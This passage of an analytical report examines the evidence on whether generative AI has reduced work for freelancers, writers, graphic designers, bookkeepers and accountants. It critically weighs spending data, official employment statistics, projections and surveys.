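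At the end of 2021, freelance platforms received 0.66 percent of these firms' total spending. By the third quarter of 2025, they received 0.14 percent, while the AI companies' share had risen from zero to 2.85 percent. The amount spent on the platforms was also falling by the third quarter of 2024 and kept falling for the rest of the period. More than half of the firms that used the platforms in spring 2022 spent nothing on them in spring 2025.

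Many of those firms would have stopped anyway, since companies often hire freelancers for one project and then have no more work for them. Suppose a fifth of buyers ordinarily stop each year. After three years,

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49,

so 49 percent would be gone without any help from AI. The sample can't replace them with newcomers either, because it includes only firms that were already buying in early 2022.

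To connect the two trends, Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022, reasoning that heavy users had the most to gain from AI. Compared with the lightest users, firms that had spent at least 75 percent on the platforms had reduced that share by 15 percentage points by the third quarter of 2025 and increased the share going to AI companies by 0.8 points. Among firms that had spent 50 to 75 percent on the platforms, the platforms' share fell by 2 points.

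Freelance spending therefore fell and AI spending rose in the same kind of firm. It is less clear whether individual firms did both, because these estimates are group averages. The averages could look the same if half of the heavy users had dropped their freelancers and the other half had started paying for ChatGPT.

The heaviest users spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from freelance platforms, and the next group spent an extra $0.30. The rounded estimates for the heaviest users, a 0.8-point rise in AI spending and a 15-point fall in freelance spending, give about $0.05, which is closer to the 20- to 25-fold saving that Stevens also reports. These figures don't measure the full cost of having AI do a freelancer's job, because they leave out the cost of the employee who writes the prompts and checks the results, as well as any AI tools from Google or Microsoft. Stevens acknowledges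 that they may also miss the cost of computing infrastructure and extra engineers.

The ratio also rests on the doubtful assumption that AI caused the whole drop in freelancers' share of spending at firms that used them heavily. A start-up might spend $9,000 of its $12,000 monthly budget on freelancers. If its budget grows to $90,000 and it still spends $9,000 on freelancers, their share falls from 75 to 10 percent even though they have lost no income. Firms that used freelancers least can't show a comparable drop, because a share of 5 percent, for example, can fall by only 5 points.

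Stevens also reports that the heaviest users' spending on the platforms was significantly higher in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so it may already have been falling before ChatGPT. Stevens considers the later drop much larger and more persistent, but growing start-ups would also produce a persistent drop.

The spending data don't separate writing from design, accounting or programming, so they can't show which freelancers lost the money. They are mainly evidence that these clients had not returned to the platforms by late 2025. In Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, the company's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, cautions that substitution within firms doesn't imply job losses across the economy.

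### Freelancers in Russia, Bangladesh and Kenya

A study from Russia's Higher School of Economics also points to a loss concentrated in writing. It found reduced activity among freelancers who work with text but no comparable decline in marketing or programming, according to *Злоба пера* (Ionina, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia. A general slump in the Russian economy would probably have affected all three. But activity is an imperfect measure of demand, since writers who find better work elsewhere also become less active. Researchers at the same university also analyzed more than 700,000 job vacancies, mostly from employers rather than freelance clients, and found isolated signs of automation in copywriting but no mass displacement, according to *ИИ не отнимает работу у россиян, показало исследование* (Ilyukhin, 2026).

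Freelancers have also been adopting AI. Strebkov (2026), in *Freelancers’ Professional Activities under the Influence of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed users of the Russian-language platform Freelance.ru in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share using AI for work had grown significantly in a year. The published summary covers how they use AI and what they think of it, so it doesn't show whether they were getting less work. If freelancers can all work faster, they may end up competing on price.

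Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025, including 11 in design and media and nine in marketing and writing. Twenty-one used generative AI, 16 said it was already replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of those 16 thought it would affect other people, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or workers in another field.

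A former graphic designer told Hasan that his community of freelancers used to have an unwritten rule against charging less than $5 for a logo, but that people now charge $1, $2 or $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. A freelancer in search and social media marketing said clients offer her less and tell her they could do the work with AI. Clients can get a lower price this way even if they don't use AI or are wrong about what it can do.

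Studies that count postings would miss a fall in prices. A designer who still makes 20 logos a month, but for $2 each instead of $5, has lost 60 percent of her income. Clients may also hire freelancers for a smaller part of each project. One web developer said that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to handle the rest.

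Hasan's interviews can't show how common any of this is. Only three of the 30 participants directly described pressure on prices, and most were students whom Hasan found through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. All of them had active profiles on a platform, so the study leaves out anyone who had already quit.

Low prices may also delay the replacement of freelancers by AI. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, argues that automation is unlikely to have its full effect immediately while platform workers remain cheap and firms are slow to adopt error-prone AI tools. A client who can buy a logo for two dollars saves little by making it herself with AI, especially if she has to try several times. The number of jobs in the cheapest parts of the market could therefore stay steady for some time while freelancers' earnings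 fall.

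## Whether salaried writers and designers have lost work

A company that stops hiring freelancers might keep its own writers and designers to direct the software and correct its output, or it might need fewer of them too a year later. The best official evidence on these employees comes from OEWS, the government's yearly survey of employers. It suggests that most writing and design occupations have lost jobs since 2022, though the losses in writing depend heavily on the starting year.

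### Official counts of writing and design jobs

The latest figures, for May 2025, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The table compares them with estimates for May 2022, the last before ChatGPT, and for 2015 and 2019. The figures for those two earlier years come from the *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the Department of Labor's equivalent for 2019. Real pay is the median hourly wage adjusted for consumer prices, which rose about 10 percent between May 2022 and May 2025.

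| Occupation | Jobs, 2015 | Jobs, 2019 | Jobs, 2022 | Jobs, 2025 | Change in jobs, 2022–25 | Change in real pay, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 43,380 | 45,860 | 54,010 | 47,940 | −11% | −4% |
| Editors | 96,690 | 95,970 | 101,430 | 91,690 | −10% | −3% |
| Technical writers | 49,770 | 50,760 | 48,620 | 45,500 | −6% | +3% |
| Graphic designers | 204,850 | 215,930 | 211,890 | 197,830 | −7% | −1% |
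| Web and digital interface designers | – | – | 97,350 | 113,330 | +16% | +14% |

The three writing occupations together lost about 19,000 jobs in three years, or 9 percent, and graphic design lost 14,000. Over the same period, total employment in the survey grew by about 5 percent.

The May 2025 OEWS estimates combine six half-yearly rounds of responses, collected from November 2022 to May 2025. The May 2022 estimates combine the previous six rounds, from late 2019 to early 2022. The two sets share no responses, so comparing them is a reasonable before-and-after test of ChatGPT's effect, although the pandemic made the earlier period unusual.

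Writers and authors were especially numerous in 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had counted 44,240 of them in May 2020, so their number apparently grew 22 percent in two years. Some of that growth may not be real, because the bureau changed its estimation method starting with the May 2021 figures. The 2022 estimate also has a relative standard error of 5 percent, so the true number could easily have been anywhere from 48,700 to 59,300. The 2025 estimate is just below that range, before allowing for its own error, and it is still about 2,000 higher than in 2019.

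How much writing work seems to have disappeared depends largely on the starting year. Writers, editors and technical writers made up 138 of every 100,000 employees in 2015, 131 in 2019, 138 again in 2022 and 119 in 2025. Before the pandemic, their share was shrinking by about 1.2 percent a year. If it had kept shrinking at that rate from its 2022 level, it would have reached 133 in 2025. The actual share was 10 percent below that, but only 2 percent below the 122 that the same rate gives from 2019.

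Graphic design doesn't have this problem. Its share was 149 per 100,000 in 2015, 147 in 2019, 143 in 2022 and 127 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 10 percent below the old trend if the trend is extended from 2022, and 12 percent if it is extended from 2019. Among employees, the evidence of an unusual loss is stronger for graphic designers than for writers, which is the reverse of what researchers found on the freelance platforms.

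The timing of the decline is odd, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 212,720 graphic designers in May 2023, and *Graphic Designers salary*, a web page that reproduces BLS data, gives 214,260 for May 2024. The number then fell by nearly 8 percent in the year to May 2025, by which time image generators had been available for almost three years.

OEWS reacts slowly because each estimate reuses responses from earlier years. Suppose a company with 100 employees reported ten designers in May 2023 and has since replaced four of them with salespeople. Because its total staff is unchanged and its 2023 response is still in the sample, the May 2025 estimate would still include ten designers there. This lag could explain why a decline appeared late, but it makes a sudden decline harder to explain. Two-thirds of the responses behind the 2025 estimate had also counted toward the 2024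 estimate. If those stayed the same, the new responses would have to contain about 23 percent fewer designers than the ones they replaced to produce the decline.

Some employers may have started reporting graphic designers as web and digital interface designers, but relabeling probably accounts for only part of the change in employment. Between 2022 and 2025, graphic designers lost about 14,000 jobs and web and digital interface designers gained about 16,000, so the two occupations combined grew by half a percent. Their work overlaps, since web designers may also create the graphics for a site. However, in May 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put web designers' median wage at $40.02 an hour, while three-quarters of graphic designers earned less than $37. Relabeling thousands of graphic designers would have lowered the web designers' median, but it rose to $50.

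Writers' employment, by contrast, fell early and then leveled off. The number of staff writers had already dropped to 49,450 in what appears to be the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate for May 2023. A year later it was 47,800, according to *Writers and Authors salary*, from the same website as the designers' figure, and it was almost the same in 2025. Employers may have reacted to ChatGPT at once, or the 2022 number may have been too high.

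Pay is harder to interpret than the number of jobs. An employer that dismisses its lowest-paid staff raises its median wage without giving anyone a raise. This may have happened among technical writers, whose median hourly wage rose from $38.44 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2022 to $43.46 in 2025 while the number of jobs fell. Among writers and authors, the median rose from $35.17 to $36.98, but the average fell from $44.02 to $41.39, even before adjusting for inflation. This can happen when the best-paid jobs disappear or start paying less. The occupation includes scriptwriters, so a slump in film and television may be part of the reason.

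Over a longer period, the pay gap looks small. Wagedex, a website that compiles BLS wage data, calculates that writers' median pay rose 21.7 percent from May 2019 to May 2025, compared with 24.5 percent for the typical occupation. Graphic designers' pay rose about 21 percent and editors' about 27 percent. Editors had therefore done better than most before their recent loss of purchasing power.

Employers have also kept hiring people who write under other job titles. Public relations specialists, who draft press releases and speeches, are among the workers most exposed to AI, but their number rose 16 percent between 2019 and 2025, from 244,730 to 283,380. That is close to the pace of growth before 2019, and all jobs grew only 6 percent over the same period. The number of reporters and other journalists fell 11 percent. The difference suggests that the decline of the news business contributed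 at least as much to journalists' job losses as chatbots' ability to write. However, public relations specialists also deal with clients and journalists, which AI can't easily do for them.

### Eighteen exposed occupations

A Bloomberg analysis of the same data, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*, looked at 18 occupations that BLS had identified as exposed to AI. Employment in them fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. One of the 18, medical secretaries, benefited from growth in health care, and employment in the other 17 fell 1.6 percent, as it had the year before.

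Most of this loss comes from customer service representatives. The 18 occupations together have about 10 million jobs, so a 1.6 percent fall in the other 17 can't be much more than 160,000 jobs. Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, general secretaries lost 31,030 and one large group of sales representatives lost 28,670. Those three losses add up to about 190,000, so the remaining 14 occupations must have gained jobs on balance.

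None of the occupations the Daily Herald names is in writing or design. The largest declines since May 2022 were among credit clerks (26 percent), broadcast announcers and disc jockeys (21 percent) and sales engineers (13 percent). BLS cautioned that its list "should not be considered exhaustive or definitive". The comparison suggests that some exposed office work is shrinking, but it doesn't show that salaried writers and designers are losing work to AI.

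Writers' 11 percent decline since 2022 would not have stood out in this group. It would not be unusual for an occupation to shrink by that much in three years for reasons specific to its industry, so the state of the media business matters here.

### Job losses in film, publishing and other media

Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, found that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs over the previous four years. Media employment had previously fallen this far for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Nearly half of the losses were in film and sound recording, where the movie and television business lost almost a third of its jobs. Written publishing lost more than 70,000 jobs. These numbers include everyone who works in an industry, such as a film studio's drivers and accountants as well as its writers.

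Film and publishing therefore account for about 165,000 of the 200,000 lost jobs, leaving roughly 35,000 for broadcasting, streaming, graphic design and the rest.

Politano acknowledges that AI's share of the losses is extremely hard to establish. Media companies say little about their use of AI, partly to avoid a public backlash and partly because it could weaken their copyrights. AI can generate a song or an illustration but can't put on a concert, and the evidence he finds most persuasive is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing.

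This is an informal difference-in-differences with live entertainment as the comparison group, but there are good reasons to think live and digital entertainment would have diverged even without AI.

Every rival explanation also predicts that live entertainment would be spared. Streaming services competed for subscribers by ordering many shows, and when they cut back, film crews lost work but concert venues did not. Studios can shoot series abroad, but theaters have to hire ushers locally. Readers have been abandoning printed newspapers and magazines for decades, and Politano himself treats the losses in publishing as partly a continuation of that trend. Viewers have also been moving from films and television to videos that other users post.

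Politano's own history of the music business weakens the contrast further. After file-sharing and then streaming reduced what musicians could earn from recordings, they relied more on concerts, with longer tours and larger venues. Live music was already gaining on recorded music long before generative AI.

The pace of the losses doesn't fit AI as the cause very well either. The industries have lost about 50,000 jobs a year for four years, with some acceleration in recent months. Image, text and video generators improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, and far more people started using them, so losses caused by AI would probably have started small and then grown quickly. Steady losses from the start look more like a decline with other causes, although AI could have become a cause later.

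AI can also reduce demand for writers by drawing readers away from publishers' sites. When a search engine uses AI to answer a question on its results page, fewer people click through to the article, and the publisher earns less from advertising. The publisher may then lay off a writer even if it has never used a chatbot. Losing readers to social media would have the same effect, so a count of publishing jobs can't separate the two causes.

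Comparing occupations within an industry would be a better test. If AI had caused the slump in film, animators should have lost more work than people whose jobs are mostly physical or personal. In a rough comparison using OEWS data, the number of special effects artists and animators fell by about a third, from 29,340 in 2019 to 19,970 in 2025, while the number of actors grew about 5 percent and the number of producers and directors about 11 percent. AI would be expected to produce this pattern, but offshoring could also explain it, because studios can send effects work abroad much more easily than acting. Part of the decline may also have come before image generators existed.

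For graphic designers, it is possible to estimate how much of the decline the troubles of film and publishing could explain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, designers made up 4.1 percent of employees at newspaper, magazine and book publishers in May 2022, and 0.94 percent in film and video. If designers lost their jobs at the same rate as everyone else in those industries, then

70,000 × 0.041 + 100,000 × 0.0094 ≈ 3,800.

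Printing firms employed another 17,340 designers. If a tenth of them also lost their jobs, the total would be about 5,500, well below the 14,000 graphic design jobs that disappeared. The 5,500 is a generous estimate because the losses Politano reports run to the summer of 2026, while the 14,000 covers losses only to May 2025.

Most of the decline must therefore have come from other employers, or from relabeling. In 2022, advertising and public relations firms employed 24,020 graphic designers and specialized design studios employed 23,480. Most of the rest were spread across other industries. AI is a plausible cause there, because these employers often need routine logos, banners and slides that image generators can produce. Higher interest rates are another plausible cause, because they lead companies to cut marketing budgets.

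### Surveys of creative workers

Job counts don't show why an employer stopped commissioning illustrations, and OEWS excludes the freelance authors and illustrators who do much of this work. Professional societies have therefore asked their members whether they have lost work to AI. The answers can help explain how members lose work to AI, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

The main difficulty is self-selection, because people who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. Suppose a society has 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 have lost work to AI. If 20 percent of those 1,000 reply, and only one in 15 of the other 9,000, the society receives 200 replies from members who have lost work and 600 from members who haven't. Among respondents, 25 percent would have lost work to AI, although the true share of members is 10 percent.

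More replies wouldn't solve this if the response rate stayed the same. With 20,000 members, the society would get 1,600 replies, and the answer would still be 25 percent. Weighting the replies to match the membership by age or region wouldn't help either, unless those traits explained who had lost work. In a survey with 800 replies from 10,000 members, 25 percent is 200 people, so the survey by itself establishes only that at least 2 percent of members say they have lost work.

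Respondents also have to guess why they lost work, because clients seldom tell them. An illustrator who has read a lot about image generators may blame them for work lost to a client's budget cut. Other respondents may not realize that a client has replaced them with AI.

Even if everyone answers accurately, the share of people who report losing work doesn't show how much work disappeared. An illustrator who lost one book cover out of 20 counts the same as one who lost her only regular client. If a quarter of illustrators each lost a tenth of their commissions, the profession would have lost 2.5 percent.

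The survey can also understate the loss. People who gave up illustration and let their membership lapse don't receive the questionnaire, and they are likely to include some of the worst affected. Asking the same people about their commissions every year, including those who leave, would avoid much of the problem. So would asking for total income before mentioning AI.

### What the official projections assume

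In its latest ten-year projections, published in August 2026, BLS says generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. It expects total US employment to grow 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. The announcement includes no separate figure for writers or designers.

The previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, were fairly optimistic about writers and designers. Wagedex lists projected growth of 3.6 percent for writers and authors, and O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists 7 percent for web and digital interface designers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected arts and design occupations as a group to grow more slowly than the average occupation, with about 84,900 openings a year. Those openings come mostly from replacing people who leave, so there can be many of them even when an occupation barely grows.

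BLS arrived at its projection of 3.6 percent growth by extending past relationships between technology, output and jobs into the future, assuming that technology will advance at its historical pace. It didn't measure what AI has done, so the figure doesn't show whether AI is displacing writers. BLS acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

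BLS makes this assumption because it has no data on how AI's effects will differ between industries. Faster productivity growth would change the projected mix of jobs only if it were faster in some industries than in others, so BLS would have to make up separate figures for, say, advertising agencies and hospitals. It prefers to leave such adjustments out until there is convincing evidence of a lasting change.

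The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sometimes adjusts its projections by judgment. *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) projects that from 2023 to 2033, employment will fall 4.4 percent for insurance claims adjusters and grow 17.1 percent for personal financial advisors. BLS expected growth for advisors, even though automated services already compete with them, because it thought people would still want human advice. Neither number is evidence of AI's effect, since BLS had to decide what that effect would be before calculating the projections.

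The same applies to a pessimistic projection. If BLS lowered its forecast for graphic designers next year because their employment fell in 2025, the forecast would add no new evidence, and citing it alongside the job count would count the same decline twice.

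## Whether bookkeeping and accounting follow the same pattern

Official counts of writers and graphic designers fell after 2022. In accounting, the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks was shrinking long before ChatGPT, while the number of accountants and auditors has kept growing. Clerks record a company's transactions and check that its books match its bank statements. Accountants and auditors decide how accounting rules apply to those transactions, certify that accounts are accurate, and advise on taxes and spending. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, clerks typically have some college education and earned a median of $50,670 in May 2025. Accountants typically have a bachelor's degree and earned a median of $83,680.

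### What software could already do

Bookkeeping clerks have been losing tasks to software for decades. Once someone enters a sale, an ordinary accounting program updates the ledgers and totals, and can produce a balance sheet or income statement on request. Many programs also import bank transactions and sort them by rules the user has set, such as filing every payment to the electricity company under utilities.

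*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) cites ratings from the research institute of Germany's employment agency of the share of each occupation's core tasks that a computer could perform. The share is 100 percent for tax clerks and 57 percent for auditors. Tax clerks mainly do bookkeeping, payroll, sales-tax filing and record-keeping, and accounting software was handling much of this before generative AI. German firms still employ tax clerks, so a score of 100 percent evidently doesn't mean that the job is about to disappear.

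Language models can also help with transactions that don't fit a simple rule. A $340 payment to a hardware store might be for a repair, new equipment or something for the owner's kitchen. A model can read the receipt, look at how the company recorded similar purchases, and suggest an account. Choi and Xie, in *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, describe software that classifies transactions, reconciles accounts and records accruals. An accrual is income or a cost recorded before money changes hands, such as December's legal work that the lawyer will bill in January. Recording accruals takes more judgment than copying a receipt, so these tools also do some of the work of junior accountants.

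In Accounting Today's *What AI will do for you in 2026*, practitioners predicted that AI would reduce human involvement in bank reconciliations and in handling bills and invoices, and one noted that AI products were starting to deal with more complex tax returns. However, the law limits who can do some accounting work. For example, an accountant who files a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission must be a licensed certified public accountant.

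### Clerks and accountants since 2015

The OEWS survey shows employment of bookkeeping clerks and accountants moving in opposite directions. The 2024 counts are from *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* and *Accountants and Auditors salary*, two unofficial web pages that reproduce BLS data.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2015 | Jobs, 2019 | Jobs, 2024 | Yearly change, 2015–19 | Yearly change, 2019–24 |
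|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.58 million | 1.51 million | 1.46 million | −1.1% | −0.8% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.23 million | 1.28 million | 1.45 million | +1.1% | +2.5% |

In 2015 employers had almost 13 clerks for every 10 accountants, and by 2024 they had about equal numbers. The number of clerks fell no faster after 2019 than before, so the data through May 2024 show no sign that ChatGPT sped up the decline. But this is a weak test, because some of the responses behind the 2024 figure date from before ChatGPT's release.

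The decline may have sped up since then. BLS's projections put the number of clerks at 1,532,400 in 2025, but that count is broader than the OEWS count because it includes the self-employed. For accountants in 2024, the broader count was about 9 percent higher. If the same was true of clerks, there were about 1,588,000 of them in 2024, and their number fell 3.5 percent in a year, which would be the fastest decline in a decade. If the difference was only 5 percent, their number hardly changed.

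Employment of accountants and auditors grew more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected. The bureau's *Accountants and Auditors* (2022) counted 1,449,800 of them in 2021 and projected fewer than 82,000 additional jobs by 2031. A later edition shows that there were already 130,000 more by 2024.

Some of these new accountants may be former clerks with new job titles. As software takes over data entry, a firm might ask its bookkeeper to analyze the accounts and start reporting her as an accountant. The data would then show one fewer clerk and one more accountant, although nobody had lost or gained a job.

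Household survey data are less encouraging. Data USA, a website that compiles government statistics, counts 1,714,965 accountants and auditors in 2024, down 11 percent from 1,927,085 in 2014. People describe their own jobs in household surveys, and some bookkeepers may well call themselves accountants, which would help explain why this count is so much higher than the employers' count. It could also explain part of the fall, if some of the people no longer counted were really clerks. Two figures ten years apart can't show whether the fall came before or after 2022.

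### How a shrinking occupation can have 144,100 openings a year

BLS projects that the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks will fall by 85,600, or 6 percent, between 2025 and 2035. That is about a ninth of the jobs BLS expects office and administrative occupations to lose. It still projects 144,100 openings for these clerks each year.

These openings are jobs that employers need to refill after someone retires, leaves the labor force or moves to another occupation. If the occupation loses about 8,600 jobs a year and employers still fill 144,100, then

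144,100 + 8,600 = 152,700

clerks must be leaving each year, or about one in ten. Employers replace roughly 94 percent of them and let the other jobs lapse.

Demand could fall much faster than BLS projects without any layoffs. If employers replaced only 80 percent of the clerks who left, the occupation would lose about 30,500 jobs a year, or 2 percent. Existing clerks might notice little, but job seekers would find a fifth fewer openings than if every departing clerk were replaced.

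BLS projects that employment of accountants will grow by 72,800 jobs, or 5 percent, from 2024 to 2034, with 124,200 openings a year. Only about 7,300 of those openings come from growth. Clerks have more openings than accountants, even though their occupation is shrinking, because more of them leave.

The number of openings can also change for reasons unrelated to demand. BLS's previous projections for clerks, as reproduced on one of the unofficial pages, showed almost the same rate of decline but 170,000 openings a year. BLS must therefore have lowered its estimate of how many clerks leave, so the 15 percent drop in openings from one year's projections to the next doesn't mean that demand for bookkeepers fell by that much.

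BLS expects software to let companies do the same bookkeeping with fewer clerks. It expects AI to make accountants more efficient without reducing overall demand for them, because a growing economy, international business and complicated tax rules will create more work. Like its projections for writers and designers, these are assumptions about AI's effects rather than measurements.

### The loss of 5,400 jobs in May 2026

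BLS publishes monthly employment for the industry that includes accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll firms. Accounting Today's *Accounting lost 5,400 jobs in May despite positive employment report* noted that employers overall added about 172,000 jobs that month. The accounting loss may not be the start of a longer decline, because it is only about 0.5 percent of the industry's jobs and BLS calculates it by adjusting for much larger seasonal swings.

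The industry hires heavily for the US tax season, which ends in mid-April. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported these totals for 2026 before seasonal adjustment:

| Month | Jobs | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,153,500 | – |
| February | 1,196,800 | +43,300 |
| March | 1,194,000 | −2,800 |
| April | 1,187,000 | −7,000 |
| May | 1,092,700 | −94,300 |

Before seasonal adjustment, the industry lost 94,300 jobs in May. BLS calculated that about 88,900 of these were the usual departures after tax season and reported the other 5,400 as a loss. If the usual drop was 6 percent larger than BLS calculated, for example because more firms kept temporary staff until the end of April, there was no underlying loss.

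First estimates also change. Accounting Today's *Employers added 50K jobs in December, minus 1.7K in accounting* reported that the industry lost 1,700 jobs in December 2025. By March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Accounting, Tax Preparation, Bookkeeping, and Payroll Services* put the December loss at 4,200, after a gain of 7,600 in November. A loss of 5,400 is within this ordinary monthly variation.

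A revision can reverse the trend. In January, CPA Trendlines' *Outlook 2026* (2026) reported that the industry had reached a record 1,163,600 jobs and was growing 2 percent a year. BLS figures published in March show no more than 1,134,000 jobs in any month from October 2025 to February 2026. BLS checks its monthly survey against employers' tax records once a year, which probably explains most of the difference.

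In the revised Bureau of Labor Statistics series, seasonally adjusted employment fell slowly, from 1,160,500 in January 2024 to 1,128,300 in February 2026, a loss of 2.8 percent. This is better evidence of a problem than any one month's figure, but the series covers everyone employed in the industry. Accountants hold roughly a third of the jobs, and the rest belong to tax preparers, payroll staff, clerks, receptionists and others. The series also leaves out most accountants, since only 23 percent work in this industry. Those employed by a hospital or a car manufacturer, for example, aren't counted.

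### Accountants who use AI

The best-known study of AI in accounting, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), measures how accountants use it but not how many accountants firms employ. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT combined a survey of 277 accountants with records of hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized companies. The records came from a firm that sells AI-based accounting software.

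Accountants who used AI reported working with 55 percent more clients per week than those who did not. They spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and more on talking to clients and checking quality. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they also reported 21 percent more billable hours in a survey covering three consecutive workweeks.

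AI users worked on 55% more clients' accounts in a typical week, but this doesn't mean that a firm with AI needs a third fewer accountants (1 / 1.55 is about 0.65). CFO Brew points out that the AI users did not have significantly more unique clients overall. An accountant with 20 clients might work on ten of their accounts in a typical week without AI and on 15 or 16 with it, and still have 20 clients. The clients would get more frequent attention, but the firm wouldn't necessarily need fewer accountants.

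AI users also finished the monthly accounts sooner. According to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's summary of the study, accountants on average closed a month's books 21.6 days after it ended, and those with AI finished 7.5 days earlier than those without. The summary subtracts 7.5 days from the average to get 14.1 days, a reduction of 35 percent.

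Better accountants could produce much of this difference simply by being the ones who choose AI. Suppose half of 100 accountants are quick and handle 12 clients a week, while the other half handle six. AI makes no difference to anyone, but 40 of the quick accountants use it and only ten of the slow ones do. The average AI user then handles

(40 × 12 + 10 × 6) / 50 = 10.8 clients,

while the average non-user handles 7.2. AI users have 50 percent more clients per week, nearly the gap that Choi and Xie found, although AI has done nothing.

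Accountants who use AI may also have different clients from those who don't. It is easier both to close the books early and to use AI when clients send tidy digital records than when they deliver a box of receipts three weeks late. Almost all of the survey's respondents also used the partner firm's software, so they are not representative of the profession.

Choi and Xie recognized this problem when they registered the study. They noted that the accounting firms had chosen to use AI, and they planned an experiment that would randomly assign AI assistance to accountants. In a pilot, participants with AI assistance categorized transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. Some of the time saved is therefore probably real, but a short experiment on set tasks can't show whether AI lets an accountant handle 5 percent more clients or 55 percent more.

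Accountants in the study with more experience also used AI more for simple tasks, such as categorizing transactions, and less for complex ones, such as accruals. They seem to know where they can trust it. This is consistent with the ADP evidence that experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared better than new ones, though Choi and Xie didn't measure hiring.

### Shortages, offshoring and graduate recruitment

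Other changes in the profession can raise or lower the statistics researchers use to look for AI's effects. The table shows how each change would normally affect them on its own in the United States.

| Change | Job postings | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounting graduates | Up, as jobs stay open longer | Up | Down |
| More retirements | Up, especially for experienced staff | Up | Down until firms find replacements |
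| Offshoring | Down | Down | Down |
| Less graduate recruitment by large firms | Down for beginners | Down for beginners | Down gradually |
| AI doing accountants' work | Down | Down | Down |

A fall in the number of accountants can therefore mean that firms want fewer of them or that they can't find enough. Job postings and pay help distinguish the two, because a shortage raises both.

Accounting began losing students well before generative AI. The number of accounting bachelor's degrees at North Carolina's public universities peaked at 774 in 2010 and then declined, according to Townsend of the state's Department of Commerce. More recently, there have been signs of a recovery. Vault reports that undergraduate enrollment in accounting has risen, although graduate enrollment fell 2.8 percent. Fortune (2026) describes young people returning to the field for job security and rising starting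 salaries. One 24-year-old had a job offer from PwC at nearly six figures as soon as he finished his degree. One would expect such offers in a shortage, though one graduate at one of the largest firms may not be typical.

Median pay doesn't suggest a severe shortage of accountants, which should have forced firms to pay more. Between May 2024 and May 2025, accountants' median pay rose 2.4 percent, while the medians for all workers and for bookkeeping clerks each rose 3.0 percent. Since May 2021, accountants' median pay has risen 8.3 percent, less than consumer prices rose in the last three of those four years alone. Accountants' median pay may have risen slowly because the occupation has been adding many beginners or promoted clerks, who earn less than the median. That would also fit the rapid growth in the number of accountants.

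Retirements create openings even when demand is flat, and they can hide the effects of AI. Suppose two of a firm's ten accountants retire and AI lets the other eight do all the work. The firm dismisses nobody and posts no vacancy. If it would otherwise have hired two graduates, AI has eliminated two jobs, but the firm's records would look the same if it had failed to find replacements.

Offshoring is the hardest of these forces to separate from AI because it removes much the same work. Routine, digital tasks that are simple to check, such as entering invoices or preparing a basic tax return, are the easiest to send abroad, and they also give an occupation a high AI exposure score. If American firms sent more bookkeeping abroad after 2022, a difference-in-differences study comparing more and less exposed occupations would attribute the lost jobs to AI. AI could also reduce offshoring, if software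 becomes cheaper than a bookkeeper abroad. In that case AI would replace foreign workers, and US employment might not change.

A large accounting firm may recruit fewer graduates because it expects AI to do their work, because it has moved that work abroad, or because fewer of its existing staff are quitting. An announcement of lower graduate recruitment isn't enough to establish which of these happened, and a firm may prefer to cite AI because that sounds better to investors than weak demand.

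Cuts to graduate hiring reduce total employment slowly, because a firm that takes on 80 graduates instead of 100 still has all its existing accountants. They could also cause a shortage of managers later, because many managers start as graduate hires. In ifa's *How AI may create a new accounting generation gap*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that beginners need experience to be productive with AI but may not get the chance to gain it.

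These forces also influence one another. A firm that can't find graduates has more reason to buy AI software or send work abroad. Its headcount may then fall after it adopts AI even though the shortage came first, and a simple before-and-after comparison would make the software look like the cause.

### Whether any study isolates AI's effect on accounting jobs

No study has yet isolated generative AI's effect on the number of accountants or bookkeepers. To do that, researchers would need to compare staff numbers at similar firms that got the technology at different times for reasons unrelated to their need for workers.

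In a German study, Brüll and colleagues randomized what they told employers about automation, not whether employers used AI. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they sent a survey to more than 80,000 email addresses, covering every licensed tax advisor in the country. They first asked how much of the work of tax clerks, certified tax assistants, tax advisors and auditors could be automated. They then showed three randomly chosen groups how their answers compared with the official ratings for some or all of these jobs. A control group saw only its own answers.

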